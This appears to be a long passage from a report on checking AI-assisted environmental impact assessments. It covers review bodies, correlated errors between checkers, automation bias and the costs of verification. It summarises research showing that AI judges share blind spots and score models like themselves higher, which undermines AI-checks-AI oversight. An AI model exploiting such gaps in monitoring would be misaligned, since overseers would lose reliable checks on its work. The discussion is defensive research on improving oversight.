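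The UK's EIA Quality Mark, a voluntary scheme for firms that coordinate assessments, is one attempt to strengthen internal review. Firms submit to an independent review of seven areas, including the competence of their teams. IEMA reported that more than fifty firms had registered by 2024, though Mark Cope wrote in the same journal that the industry as a whole did not treat the mark as a benchmark. Because the mark applies to the firm, a client cannot use it to tell whether anyone checked a particular AI output. There is little evidence that internal review improves reports, partly because firms rarely share drafts from before and after a review.

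#### An outside reviewer

An outside reviewer doesn't have to criticise a colleague and may have experience of hill sites that nobody at the consultancy has. But the proponent still picks the reviewer, sets the questions and may be able to keep an unwelcome answer private. A contract can reduce these problems by setting a fee that doesn't depend on the finding, giving the reviewer the raw data, and requiring the proponent to publish the review in full. New South Wales has made a related kind of sign-off compulsory, but there is little evidence so far on whether reports have improved.

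#### The authority's own staff

Officials do not depend on the proponent for their next contract, and they can demand missing information. Lachlan Wilkinson, a consultant at JBS&G Australia, writes in IEMA's journal that governments in Australia and New Zealand are frustrated by the poorer reports, which take a long time to fix. Government reviews evidently catch weak reports, but only after submission. If a bat survey missed September, the team may then have to wait almost a year to repeat it.

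Many authorities are short of specialists, and some have an interest in the result. Landcom's *Guidelines for Division 5.1 assessments* describe a New South Wales procedure for activities that public bodies carry out or approve, so the same body can be both proponent and reviewer. Commissie mer records that the minister who wanted to change the air traffic rules at Schiphol also requested the review.

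#### The Netherlands Commission for Environmental Assessment

The Dutch government set up the Netherlands Commission for Environmental Assessment (NCEA) in 1987 to advise authorities on the quality of assessment reports. It does not write the reports, which usually come from consultancies, or take part in decisions (NCEA, *Netherlands Commission for Environmental Assessment*). Its secretariat puts together a new group of experts for each case, and their advice is not binding (Laeven, 2012, *EIA/SEA quality review in the Netherlands*). The group can therefore include a bat ecologist for a wind farm or an acoustician for an airport. When the law requires a review, the NCEA in principle has six weeks (NCEA, *What is Environmental Assessment?*).

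Site visits and public comments also give the experts some independence from the proponent's data. The NCEA took public comments into account in more than 60% of its advice in 2018, according to its *Fewer advisory reports*.

Commissie mer's *Jaarverslag milieueffectrapportage 2025* (2026) shows that only six of the 68 reports the NCEA reviewed that year contained all the essential information. The gaps in the other 62 often concerned nature, water, noise, health or landscape. The NCEA also reviewed 17 reports that had been expanded or changed after an earlier review, and found that three now had enough information. In 2024, eight out of 25 did (Commissie mer, 2026). Over the two years, about a quarter of the revised reports passed.

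These figures are good evidence that an outside group finds gaps that the authors and their colleagues left, but weaker evidence that reports improve. A report fails if any essential information is missing, so a revised version may be much better and still fail. Nobody has compared these reports with similar ones that went without a review, and the NCEA itself decides what counts as complete. A smaller set of cases suggests that early advice has some influence. Of eight reports the NCEA reviewed partway through in 2025, six had already received its advice on scope, and in five of those the authors had clearly followed at least part of it.

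How often authorities use the NCEA depends on whether review is compulsory and who pays for it. The government made review compulsory less often and, from mid-2014, charged authorities for it. The number of advisory reports fell by about 25% in 2015, according to the NCEA's *Annual report 2015*. The consultancy Berenschot later found that the fees deterred many municipalities. Demand has since recovered, and in 2024 authorities asked for advice in 101 cases where the law did not require it. Small municipalities still seldom request advice voluntarily, although they are probably the least likely to have their own specialists, such as bat ecologists.

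In March 2025 the newspaper NRC reported that the NCEA had softened an earlier review on Schiphol under pressure from the airport and the ministry. Members of parliament asked whether "incorrect" had become "partly inconsistent" and "wrongly" had become "debatable". The infrastructure minister, Madlener (2025), denied that anyone had put the NCEA under pressure. According to the answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of parliament, the NCEA did change some wording, but on its own authority and without changing the thrust of the advice.

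That ministry also supervises the NCEA's office and approves its fees, as Commissie mer's *Financieel jaarverslag 2025* (2026) shows. This weakens the NCEA's independence, though its blunt advice on Schiphol in 2026 suggests that it can still criticise its supervisor's plans.

#### A lender's consultant

Many banks that lend to large projects have signed the Equator Principles, a voluntary set of environmental and social standards for project finance. According to Open Risk Manual's *Equator Principle 7*, an independent consultant reviews the assessment, management plans and consultation records for every project in Category A, the category with the most serious potential effects. The consultant also comments on or proposes a plan for bringing the project up to standard.

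One party can hire and pay a consultant who works on behalf of another. Asia Society's *Equator Principles 4* lists hiring the consultant among the borrower's duties, while the Equator Principles Association's *Guidance note on the selection and scope of work* (2022) describes the consultant as working on behalf of the lenders. But when a project affects Indigenous peoples in certain ways, the lender itself must appoint an independent consultant to assess how the proponent consulted them, according to Clifford Chance's *Equator Principles IV Finalised* (2019).

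A lender can refuse to fund the project, so its consultant has more influence than the NCEA. But the consultant looks for risks to the loan, so it may pay little attention to a harm that is unlikely to delay the project or damage the lender's reputation. The review may also come after the authority has approved the project, and residents may never see it.

At the World Bank, borrowers are responsible for the assessment and the Bank's staff review it. The Bank can also require independent experts on high-risk or contentious projects. Mark King, who used to lead its work on environmental and social standards, writes in IEMA's journal that the Bank has more than 550 specialists in this field but also relies heavily on short-term consultants whose quality it cannot easily guarantee. Some staff rotate into these roles with little relevant expertise. King's account is one insider's view, and neither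 it nor the Equator documents measure whether lenders' reviews improve reports.

### Accreditation

Accreditation shows that a person has met a professional standard, but not that they are independent of the report, as a scheme in Australia and New Zealand illustrates.

The Environment Institute of Australia and New Zealand started its Certified Environmental Practitioner (CEnvP) scheme in 2004 and certified its first impact assessment specialist in 2010. Applicants write a short essay, submit four of their recent reports, provide references and attend an interview with three certified specialists. The panel recommends whether to certify the applicant, and the scheme's board decides. Certificate holders must keep up their training, pay renewal fees and follow a code of ethics.

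Few people wanted the specialist certificate while it was voluntary, and Wilkinson counts only 30 in the first ten years. New South Wales then changed its regulations (NSW Legislation, 2021), and since 1 July 2022 every environmental impact statement for a major project has needed a declaration from a Registered Environmental Assessment Practitioner (REAP). By June 2024 the CEnvP scheme had certified 50 REAPs and the Planning Institute of Australia another 126, to cover about 90 statements a year.

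CEnvP explains that the REAP declares the statement compliant, complete, accurate and legible before the government puts it on public display. Anyone unhappy with a REAP's conduct can complain to the professional body, which can withdraw the certificate, so a named person is accountable for the declaration.

The NSW Department of Planning's *REAP Scheme FAQs* advise that the REAP should ideally oversee or take part in preparing the whole statement. A REAP who does this will know the work well but will also be vouching for their own work. Certification tests whether someone can lead an assessment across many subjects, so a client still needs a bat ecologist for the bat chapter.

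A review after the first year found that the scheme's management was working and its entry criteria were appropriate. It also recommended reporting on the overall quality of statements over time, which is needed to tell whether compulsory sign-off has improved them. The department planned a fuller review for 2025. In IEMA's journal, Erica van den Honert and Fiona Gainsford describe the early signs as promising, but van den Honert is a senior official in the department that oversees the scheme and Gainsford is a consultant who is a REAP. According to the NSW Department of Planning's *Registered Environmental Assessment Practitioner Scheme*, some of the department's own staff have taken the certificate. This may do as much for quality as the declarations, because those officials do not work for the proponent.

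### What these arrangements need to add for AI

All five arrangements predate the common use of LLMs. The NCEA dates from 1987, the New South Wales rule from 2021, and the guidance on lenders' consultants from July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. All five assume that a person wrote the report and can explain the reasoning behind it.

A reviewer of an AI-assisted report needs four more things:

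- a list of the outputs that AI produced, including any that never reached the report
- the prompts, with the name and version of the tool
- the raw outputs, before anyone edited them
- the original data, such as the bat recordings and not just the table of labels

The prompts can reveal an assumption the user planted, as with the transformer oil in the South African screening test. Comparing the raw output with the final text shows whether somebody removed an inconvenient finding. The disclosure Bingham and colleagues call for does not cover prompts or raw outputs, so a reviewer who wants them has to request them.

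How a reviewer gets access to the prompts and other AI material depends on the arrangement. A consultancy can give the second specialist access to the project's AI accounts. A proponent can require access in an outside reviewer's contract, and a bank can do so in its consultant's terms of reference. An authority can request the material along with the report and pass it to the NCEA or a similar body, if there is one. New South Wales could add a line on AI to the REAP's declaration. Prompts may contain commercial secrets or the location of a rare species' roost, so a reviewer may have to see them in confidence.

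Access helps little if the reviewer cannot interpret the material. The NCEA already chooses its experts case by case, so it could add someone who understands bat classifiers to a group that includes a bat ecologist.

### Why shared blind spots matter

Two checkers are better than one only to the extent that they miss different errors. Suppose each misses 20% of the errors in a report. If their misses are independent, the second checker misses 20% of the errors the first one missed, which leaves 4% of all the errors undetected.

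In practice, an error that one person misses is often hard for the next person too. Correlation measures this overlap. At 0, knowing that the first checker missed an error says nothing about whether the second one will. At 1, two checkers with the same miss rate miss exactly the same errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for pairs of AI models that works equally well for people:

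share that both miss = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of errors that each checker misses, and r is the correlation between their misses. If each checker misses 0.2 of the errors and the correlation is 0.5, the share that both miss is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.12. Twelve errors in 100 therefore survive, three times as many as if their misses were uncorrelated.

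| Correlation between misses | Errors that survive both checks, out of 100 | Share of the first checker's misses that the second one catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12 | 40% |
| 1 | 20 | None |

The 0.5 figure is illustrative, since nobody has measured the correlation between specialists who check assessment reports, but the true value is unlikely to be zero. Two ecologists who trained on the same guidance and have only worked in lowland woods may both forget the access track's stream crossings. Two people who read the same summary will both miss what it leaves out. If money influences both checkers, they may both notice an error and still not press the point.

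A client can reduce the number of surviving errors by choosing a second checker who has a different background or who misses fewer errors. Starting from a correlation of 0.5, a different background might halve the correlation to 0.25. A better checker might miss 10% of errors instead of 20%. Either change lowers the share of errors that survive from 12% to 8%. A checker who is different but much less able may therefore add very little.

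### When one AI checks another

A consultancy might ask a second LLM to review what the first one wrote, because an LLM can compare all 400 claims in a report with their sources in the time a specialist needs to check a few. This review could find errors, but it would not count as independent verification.

#### The case for it

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems in subjects such as mathematics, logic and factual knowledge. It measured how much more likely an answer was to be right once a checking model had accepted it. Models gained little from checking their own answers and more from a checker outside their own family of closely related models. The largest gains were in mathematics and logic. A second LLM may therefore be more useful for checking a noise calculation than for checking an account of what a cairn means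 to local families.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested a task closer to document review, using 30 pieces of AI-written code, tutorials and presentation scripts with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that had written the material, each in a new session, together found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of these with a review by a different leading model raised the figure to 56.7%.

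That is a useful gain, but it may not come from the difference between the models. Two reviews by the other leading model did about as well as the mixed pair, so that model may simply have been the better reviewer. A cheaper model from another developer did no better than the original model. The original model also did little better in a new session, where its combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms was 28.6%, compared with 27.1% in the old one. That gap could be due to chance. Song's study is small and has a single author, and some of its records for the original model could not be traced back to the model's raw output. Even the mixed pair missed more than four in ten errors.

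#### The case against it

LLMs tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time, while random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. The overlap was greater between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

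National law is a worrying case because screening depends on it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote could not identify which. A team that asks several LLMs about a list of legal triggers and accepts the majority's answer could do worse than if it used one good model, and much worse than if it read the law.

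Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a skill that matters for checking references, which is deciding whether one statement follows from another. Nine models from seven families served as judges. Kohli estimated how many independent votes they were worth with the formula

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of judges and r the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the answer is 2.18. The corresponding figures for people on three sets of items ranged from 4.0 to 5.8. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, although independent judges of the same ability would almost never have been wrong together. People also disagree about many of these items, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings. On this evidence, agreement between the three AI tools that IAIA's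 drafters used for cross-checking would have added less than it seems.

Different AI models' predictions also tend to be wrong in similar ways. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people. If all three models estimated that the wind farm would kill about ten bats a year, their agreement would be little more reassuring than a single estimate.

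An AI checker may also overrate work that resembles its own. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that nine AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were similar to theirs, even after controlling for those models' accuracy.

Choosing an AI checker from another developer may help only a little. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge true and false claims. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the models' judgements, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Both methods read the judgements from the models' internal activity rather than their written answers, so the exact figures may not carry over to a chatbot.

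#### How to use an AI checker

Most of these tests used models that developers have since replaced. Newer models probably miss fewer errors, and that could outweigh a higher correlation between the errors they miss. If two checkers each miss 5% of errors, with a correlation of 0.8, both will miss about 4%, the same as two independent checkers that each miss 20%. But nobody has published such miss rates for assessment reports, so a consultancy that wants to rely on a low miss rate would have to plant errors in its own drafts and count how many the AI finds.

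Until then, it makes sense to add an AI review to the specialist's check without shortening that check. The reviewer should be a strong model from a different developer and should receive the original sources as well as the draft. Its objections are worth following up because a person can check each one against the evidence, but its approval is little reason to trust the draft.

One simple test needs no expert. Gorbett and colleagues put a claim and its opposite to the same model separately, and a model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. A project manager could ask an LLM whether a study shows that bats avoid open hilltops, and then ask in a new session whether it shows that they do not. If the LLM answers yes both times, somebody has to read the study. One yes and one no do not show that the answers are correct, because a model can be consistently wrong.

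## Whether the checkers have the skill and attention to find errors

A specialist can check the right source at the right stage and still miss an error. They may not know enough to recognise it, or they may have read so many correct pages that they have stopped looking closely. Most research on this comes from medicine and software, where it is easier to find out afterwards who was right.

### Knowing the subject and knowing how AI fails

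A checker needs to know both the subject and how AI goes wrong in it. An ecologist who knows bats but not AI will probably look for the mistakes a human colleague makes. A colleague who is unsure of a figure usually hedges, and one who has misunderstood a survey tends to write a muddled account of it. An LLM can write a clear, confident chapter around a number it made up, so clear writing is no longer a sign that the writer understood the data. The ecologist may also assume that a classifier's score of 0.9 means nine in ten such labels are right, which is safe to assume only if somebody has tested the scores on recordings like those from the site being assessed.

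A checker who knows AI but not bats will look up the references and read the prompt for planted assumptions. They could still accept a chapter based on bat surveys from early March, because the dates are real and correctly reported. Only an ecologist would object that most bats in a cool climate are hibernating then.

Two people can supply this knowledge between them, but only if they look at the output together. In the air-pollution problem described earlier, a programmer could have found GPT-5.5's coefficients in the code without knowing they were the wrong ones, while an air-quality specialist might never have opened the code.

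The Institution of Environmental Sciences (IES), a UK professional body, discussed this question at a joint event with archaeologists. According to IES's *Digging into digital*, participants expected that professionals would still need their traditional knowledge to check AI's work. They also thought that one training session is not enough to make someone literate in AI, and that a team should find out early whether everyone using AI on a piece of work is equally literate. These are professional opinions, not a test of what training achieves, but they are consistent with the experiments below.

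### What Principle 7 leaves undefined

Principle 7 limits the use of AI to people with professional knowledge and experience of AI, but Bingham and colleagues do not define how much is enough or who decides. Someone who has used a chatbot every day for a year and someone who has trained a bat classifier both have experience of AI, but neither is ready to check the other's work.

Principle 7 also covers only people who use AI. An official who reviews an AI-written chapter without using AI has at least as much need to know how LLMs fail as the consultant who used one to write it.

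A syllabus for checkers could start from a course used in medicine. Physicians in a Pakistani trial, described below, had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. A course for impact assessment would also have to cover classifiers and predictive models, the kinds of error that can't be seen in the text, and how to read a prompt or a log.

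It is unclear how much such a course achieves. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), the announcement of a talk at a Saudi university, credits AI-literacy training with a gain of 27.5 percentage points in diagnostic accuracy. The figure appears to come from *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial in which all 60 participants had AI training. Because the trial had no untrained group, it could not show how much of any gain came from the course.

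A test would define competence better than a number of hours. An examiner could plant errors in several AI-drafted chapters, including some omissions, then count how many the candidate finds and how many correct passages the candidate wrongly flags. Planting more errors gives a more precise estimate. A candidate who finds eight out of ten might have a true detection rate from about 44% to 97%, while 40 out of 50 narrows the range to about 66% to 90%. The examiner should spread the errors thinly, because a chapter full of mistakes is much easier to distrust than a real one. Bodies that already certify impact assessment specialists could add a test like this to their interviews.

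### How automation bias develops

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough scrutiny. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that it leads people to follow wrong advice and to overlook problems that the system did not flag.

Suppose an ecologist is checking a chapter on bats written by an LLM. It makes 400 factual claims, 12 of them wrong, but it is well written and uses the right terms. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that fluent explanations make an LLM's advice seem more credible, and nothing in the first few pages gives the ecologist a reason to doubt the chapter.

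The ecologist looks up a dozen claims and finds them all correct. With about 32 correct claims for every wrong one, a dozen chosen at random have about a 69% chance of containing no errors. The ecologist may naturally conclude that the tool is reliable and look up fewer claims from then on. The next few checks will probably pass too, which will strengthen the habit.

Eventually the ecologist reaches a sentence that says the barn colony has 40 bats. The survey counted 140. Having read the answer first, the ecologist only asks whether there is reason to doubt it instead of working out the number independently, and 40 is plausible for a barn. The survey count is in an appendix that takes ten minutes to find, and the ecologist reads on without checking it. People defer to AI more often as its answers become harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review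 of AI in medical education.

Carelessness is a poor explanation for this, because the ecologist focused where errors seemed likely, and past experience with the tool suggested they were unlikely here.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment that deliberately reproduced this sequence with mammograms. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. An error rate of 12 in 40 is higher than one would hope for in a real product, so the experiment is better evidence that trust can mislead experts than of how often it does.

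An AI system's explanation of its reasoning may not help checkers find its errors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, seeing the model's reasoning did not make physicians less affected by its biased answers. Research cited in *Trusting the Tool* may explain this result. It found that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking an answer easier than doing the task alone. For the bat colony, a link to the page with the count would help a checker more than a paragraph on why 40 is a reasonable number.

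### Three experiments with professionals

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the Pakistani trial, which ran from June to August 2025. Forty-four physicians who had completed the 20-hour course diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual reference sources. Half had access to the unaltered recommendations, and the other half to a version in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases.

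Physicians given the unaltered AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given the flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points, with a plausible range of 8 to 20. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. All the physicians had studied the AI's weaknesses and were free to disregard its recommendations.

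KAUST's announcement wrongly describes this as a drop "relative to unassisted physicians". The comparison group received correct AI advice. The trial therefore measured how much worse physicians did with bad advice than with good advice, and cannot show whether they would have done better without AI.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images before and after seeing an AI's estimate. The researchers recorded whether each estimate was above or below 25%. In 67 of 560 assessments, the experts switched to the AI's side of that threshold. They corrected their own mistake in 29 of these and abandoned a correct answer in 38. Time pressure did not make such reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

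The 38 bad reversals amount to about 7% of all assessments. The rate among the AI's wrong answers must have been higher, because the total includes every case in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that writing down one's own view first reduces over-reliance. It probably does, but the 38 reversals suggest that some experts will still give up a correct answer when they see a different one.

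Long documents are even harder to check. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) gave eight machine-learning researchers an hour each to review a scientific paper that an AI system had written about its own work. The paper contained 36 planted errors, which an LLM had proposed and the research team had screened to remove any that were obvious or impossible to find in an hour.

Four of the reviewers had the paper and the computer code but no AI tools, and together they found one planted error. The other four also had the AI system's step-by-step records and an "audit agent", an AI tool that searched those records and answered questions about them. These four found an average of 3.5 planted errors each.

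| | Paper and code only | With records and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 4 | 4 |
| Problems reported per reviewer | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Reports that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |
| Planted errors found per reviewer, out of 36 | 0.25 | 3.5 |

Eight people is a very small sample, and Queen and colleagues were testing their own product. Some of the reported errors that were not planted may also have been fair criticisms of the paper. Still, even the better-equipped reviewers missed about nine in ten of the planted errors. That is a reason to worry about any plan to have an ecologist read a long AI-written chapter in an afternoon.

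The records may have helped as much as the agent did. In a separate test, Queen and colleagues gave an AI auditor 50 claims, half of which they had falsified. On a scale from 0 to 1 for finding the false claims without raising false alarms, it scored 0.965 with the full records and 0.268 with only the report. People still had to judge what the agent told them. One reviewer pointed to a figure that contradicted the agent's objection, and the agent withdrew it.

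Other remedies are less certain. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a person's first experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later. It would therefore make sense to show checkers a tool's failures first, the reverse of starting with ten correct mammograms. Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial, begun in January 2026, of accuracy reminders and colour-coded confidence signals. The colours would help only as far as they are accurate, and checkers might stop reading the passages marked green.

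### Green's case against relying on human oversight

If trained professionals miss this much, a rule that requires them to check AI may achieve less than intended. Ben Green of the University of Michigan thinks such rules can do harm. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents, many of which concern software that advises officials on individual people, such as by scoring how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

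These policies allow governments to use an algorithm on the condition that a person oversees it. The argument against them is that people cannot reliably do this. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overruled risk scores, typically in harmful ways, such as detaining people whom the software had recommended for release. The condition therefore protects nobody, yet it makes a faulty system acceptable, because the agency and the supplier can point to the human overseer, who takes the blame when something goes wrong.

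For the wind farm, a consultancy might propose to replace the autumn bat survey with a model's predictions and promise that a qualified ecologist will verify them. An authority that would have refused the predictions alone might accept them with the ecologist's signature. But without autumn recordings, the ecologist has nothing to compare the predictions with, so the signature adds no evidence. If the turbines later kill a migrating colony, people will ask why the ecologist approved the chapter.

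Green also objects that none of the policies defines "meaningful". The US Interior Department uses the same word when it promises "meaningful human oversight" for its AI.

Some evidence suggests that people are better overseers than Green claims. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers, who had no stake in the task and a reason to finish quickly. All four studies that found no bias used experts doing tasks from their own work. The few studies that did find bias under those conditions found much less of it. Green's own paper mentions child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. However, the Pakistani physicians were experts doing a familiar kind of task, and bad advice still lowered their scores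 by 14 points.

A better reply is that Green criticizes something narrower than verification. Green defines human oversight as a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction. A judge with a risk score usually has no second source of evidence about what the defendant will do, whereas an ecologist can check an AI's output against the original recordings. Someone checking a speech-recognition draft of a medical note may also be able to compare it with the audio or with the doctor's memory of what was said. *For the record*, a survey of research on clinical documentation, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in such notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

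Green's argument is therefore a strong objection to rules that only require somebody to review AI output, but a much weaker one to checks that use fresh evidence. It also suggests that the authority should ask what the specialist will compare the output with before accepting any promise of verification.

Green proposes "institutional oversight" rather than abandoning human oversight or banning algorithms. An agency must first justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public then reviews the justification, and the agency may use the algorithm only after that review and approval.

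Scoping is already a suitable stage of impact assessment for this. The proponent could list the planned uses of AI, the check for each one and any evidence that the check finds errors, such as results from a test with planted mistakes. The authority and the public could then object before anyone cancels a survey. This approach would be harder to apply to AI that a specialist decides to use halfway through drafting, so the authority would need to ask for an update.

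### When the AI is the better judge

The opposite objection is that a specialist may make a good AI output worse. Microsoft AI reported in *Building Medical Superintelligence* in October 2026 that its diagnostic system had reached the right answer in 83% of very hard simulated cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%. A physician who replaced the system's answer with their own whenever the two differed would have lowered its score considerably.

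Whether a checker helps depends on how many wrong answers they put right and how many right answers they spoil. If the AI is wrong in a share e of cases, and the checker fixes a share f of the wrong answers and spoils a share s of the right ones, then

net gain = f × e − s × (1 − e)

The table assumes a checker who fixes half of the AI's wrong answers.

| AI's wrong answers, out of 100 | Fixed by the checker | Share of right answers the checker can spoil before doing net harm |
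|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 33% |
| 17 | 8.5 | 10% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.6% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5% |

The checker has to become more careful as the AI improves. If the AI is right 83% of the time, this checker can wrongly overrule it in one case out of ten without increasing the total number of wrong answers. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the same behaviour would leave seven more wrong answers per hundred than no checking.

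Trials with real physicians have had similar results. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an early trial in which physicians with an LLM scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial in which physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. However, physicians with AI did not do clearly better than the AI alone.

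This is a good reason not to let specialists overrule AI on instinct, but a weaker reason to exclude them from checking. A specialist who changes an answer only when the recordings or the law contradict it should rarely replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

The comparison with diagnosis is also imperfect in two ways. Microsoft's system could ask questions and order tests, and the simulated case already contained the results. On the hill, September bat data exist only if someone put out a detector that month. The physicians were also generalists facing very hard cases, whereas the person checking a bat chapter should be a bat specialist.

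A diagnosis can also turn out to be right or wrong, but impact predictions are seldom publicly checked against outcomes. Fitzgerald and Taylor, quoted by Bond and Dusík, call the shortage of published monitoring and follow-up assessments "embarrassing". If nobody publishes how many bats the turbines killed, nobody can show whether an AI system or an ecologist predicts bat deaths better. AI developers also have few real outcomes to train a better model on.

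Significance ratings can't be checked against a set of correct answers, because significance depends partly on what people value. An AI system might correctly predict that three bats will die each year, but whether that loss is acceptable in exchange for the electricity depends on the law, the authority and the people affected. A model trained on past assessment reports could learn to imitate their ratings, but a close match would show only that it had learned what earlier assessors thought acceptable.

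For some tasks, a team can test whether experts or an AI system are more accurate. Ecologists and a classifier can both label recordings of bats that somebody has caught and identified, and whichever does better can provide the default answer. A specialist should still check for omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all pieces of information Litvak had deleted from the papers. Litvak did not count false alarms, so the systems may also have flagged much that was correct.

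### What juniors lose when they check instead of write

A junior ecologist who writes the wind farm's bat chapter has to decide how to handle the 20 nights when the detector was off. If they get it wrong, a senior colleague will explain why. If they instead receive a finished chapter from an LLM, they see an average of 14 passes a night and no sign that the missing nights required a decision.

Respondents to Bond and Dusík's small survey feared that AI would take over the routine tasks through which juniors learn to analyse, write and interpret. Juniors who miss that practice may lack the expertise to evaluate AI outputs critically, which is the job the respondents expected practitioners to move into. Overuse could also damage the credibility of young consultants who have yet to build a reputation. The respondents saw benefits for juniors too, since AI can explain unfamiliar methods, provide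 consistent examples of professional reporting and free up time for more complex work.

These are expectations, and the evidence from other occupations comes mostly from interviews. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) is based on interviews with 13 interns and junior software developers, who decided whether to use AI mainly by whether they could check the result. That rule is sensible, but it depends on skills they were still acquiring. The study describes a "formative paradox" in which AI encourages shallow learning, which weakens the critical judgement that employers now want. Some junior recruiters interviewed for *Resume-ing Control* (2026) feared they could not do parts of their job without AI.

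Measurements are scarcer, but two findings support the worry. *Trusting the Tool* cites research on knowledge work in which people with fluent AI help felt they understood a great deal but learned the least. In the mammogram experiment, wrong suggestions reduced the accuracy of inexperienced readers far more than that of very experienced ones. If experience protects against automation bias, a profession that gives its juniors less experience will have weaker checkers in ten years, when those juniors are the senior specialists. No study has followed impact assessment staff long enough to show whether this happens.

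Employers can influence how much their staff rely on AI. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) cites a study in which junior developers alternated between relying on AI too much and avoiding it, and in which company policy shaped their use more than personal preference did. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that giving users feedback on their own thinking reduced how much of it they handed over to an LLM.

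A consultancy could have juniors write some first drafts and show them the AI's version only when they have finished. The junior would then compare the two drafts and explain each difference to a senior colleague, with the survey data open. This gives the junior practice in writing and checking, and gives the senior colleague a second account of the bats, independent of the LLM's. This takes longer than correcting the AI's draft.

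## The time, money and staff that checking needs

Every careful check costs money. For example, a consultancy that has juniors write a chapter before they see the AI's version has to pay for the extra hours. AI saves time only if drafting, checking and correcting together take less time than doing the work by hand.

### The cost rule on one chapter

Suppose an ecologist needs 40 hours to write the wind farm's bat chapter by hand, starting from finished surveys. With an LLM, the draft takes 2 hours, mostly for gathering files and writing the prompt. The draft contains 200 factual claims, and 20 of them are wrong. Checking a claim against its source takes 6 minutes on average, and correcting an error takes 30 minutes.

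| Hours | By hand | AI draft, every claim checked | AI draft, one claim in ten checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 40 | 2 | 2 |
| Checking | Part of the 40 | 20 | 2 |
| Correcting | Part of the 40 | 10 | 1 |
| Total | 40 | 32 | 5 |
| AI errors left | None | None, if the checker catches them all | About 18 |

With a full check, the AI route saves 8 hours, or 20%. The saving disappears if each check takes 8.4 minutes instead of 6, or if the draft contains 36 errors instead of 20. The 8-hour figure also excludes time spent looking for omissions. If the ecologist spends four hours listing what the chapter should cover and comparing the list with the draft, the saving falls to 10%.

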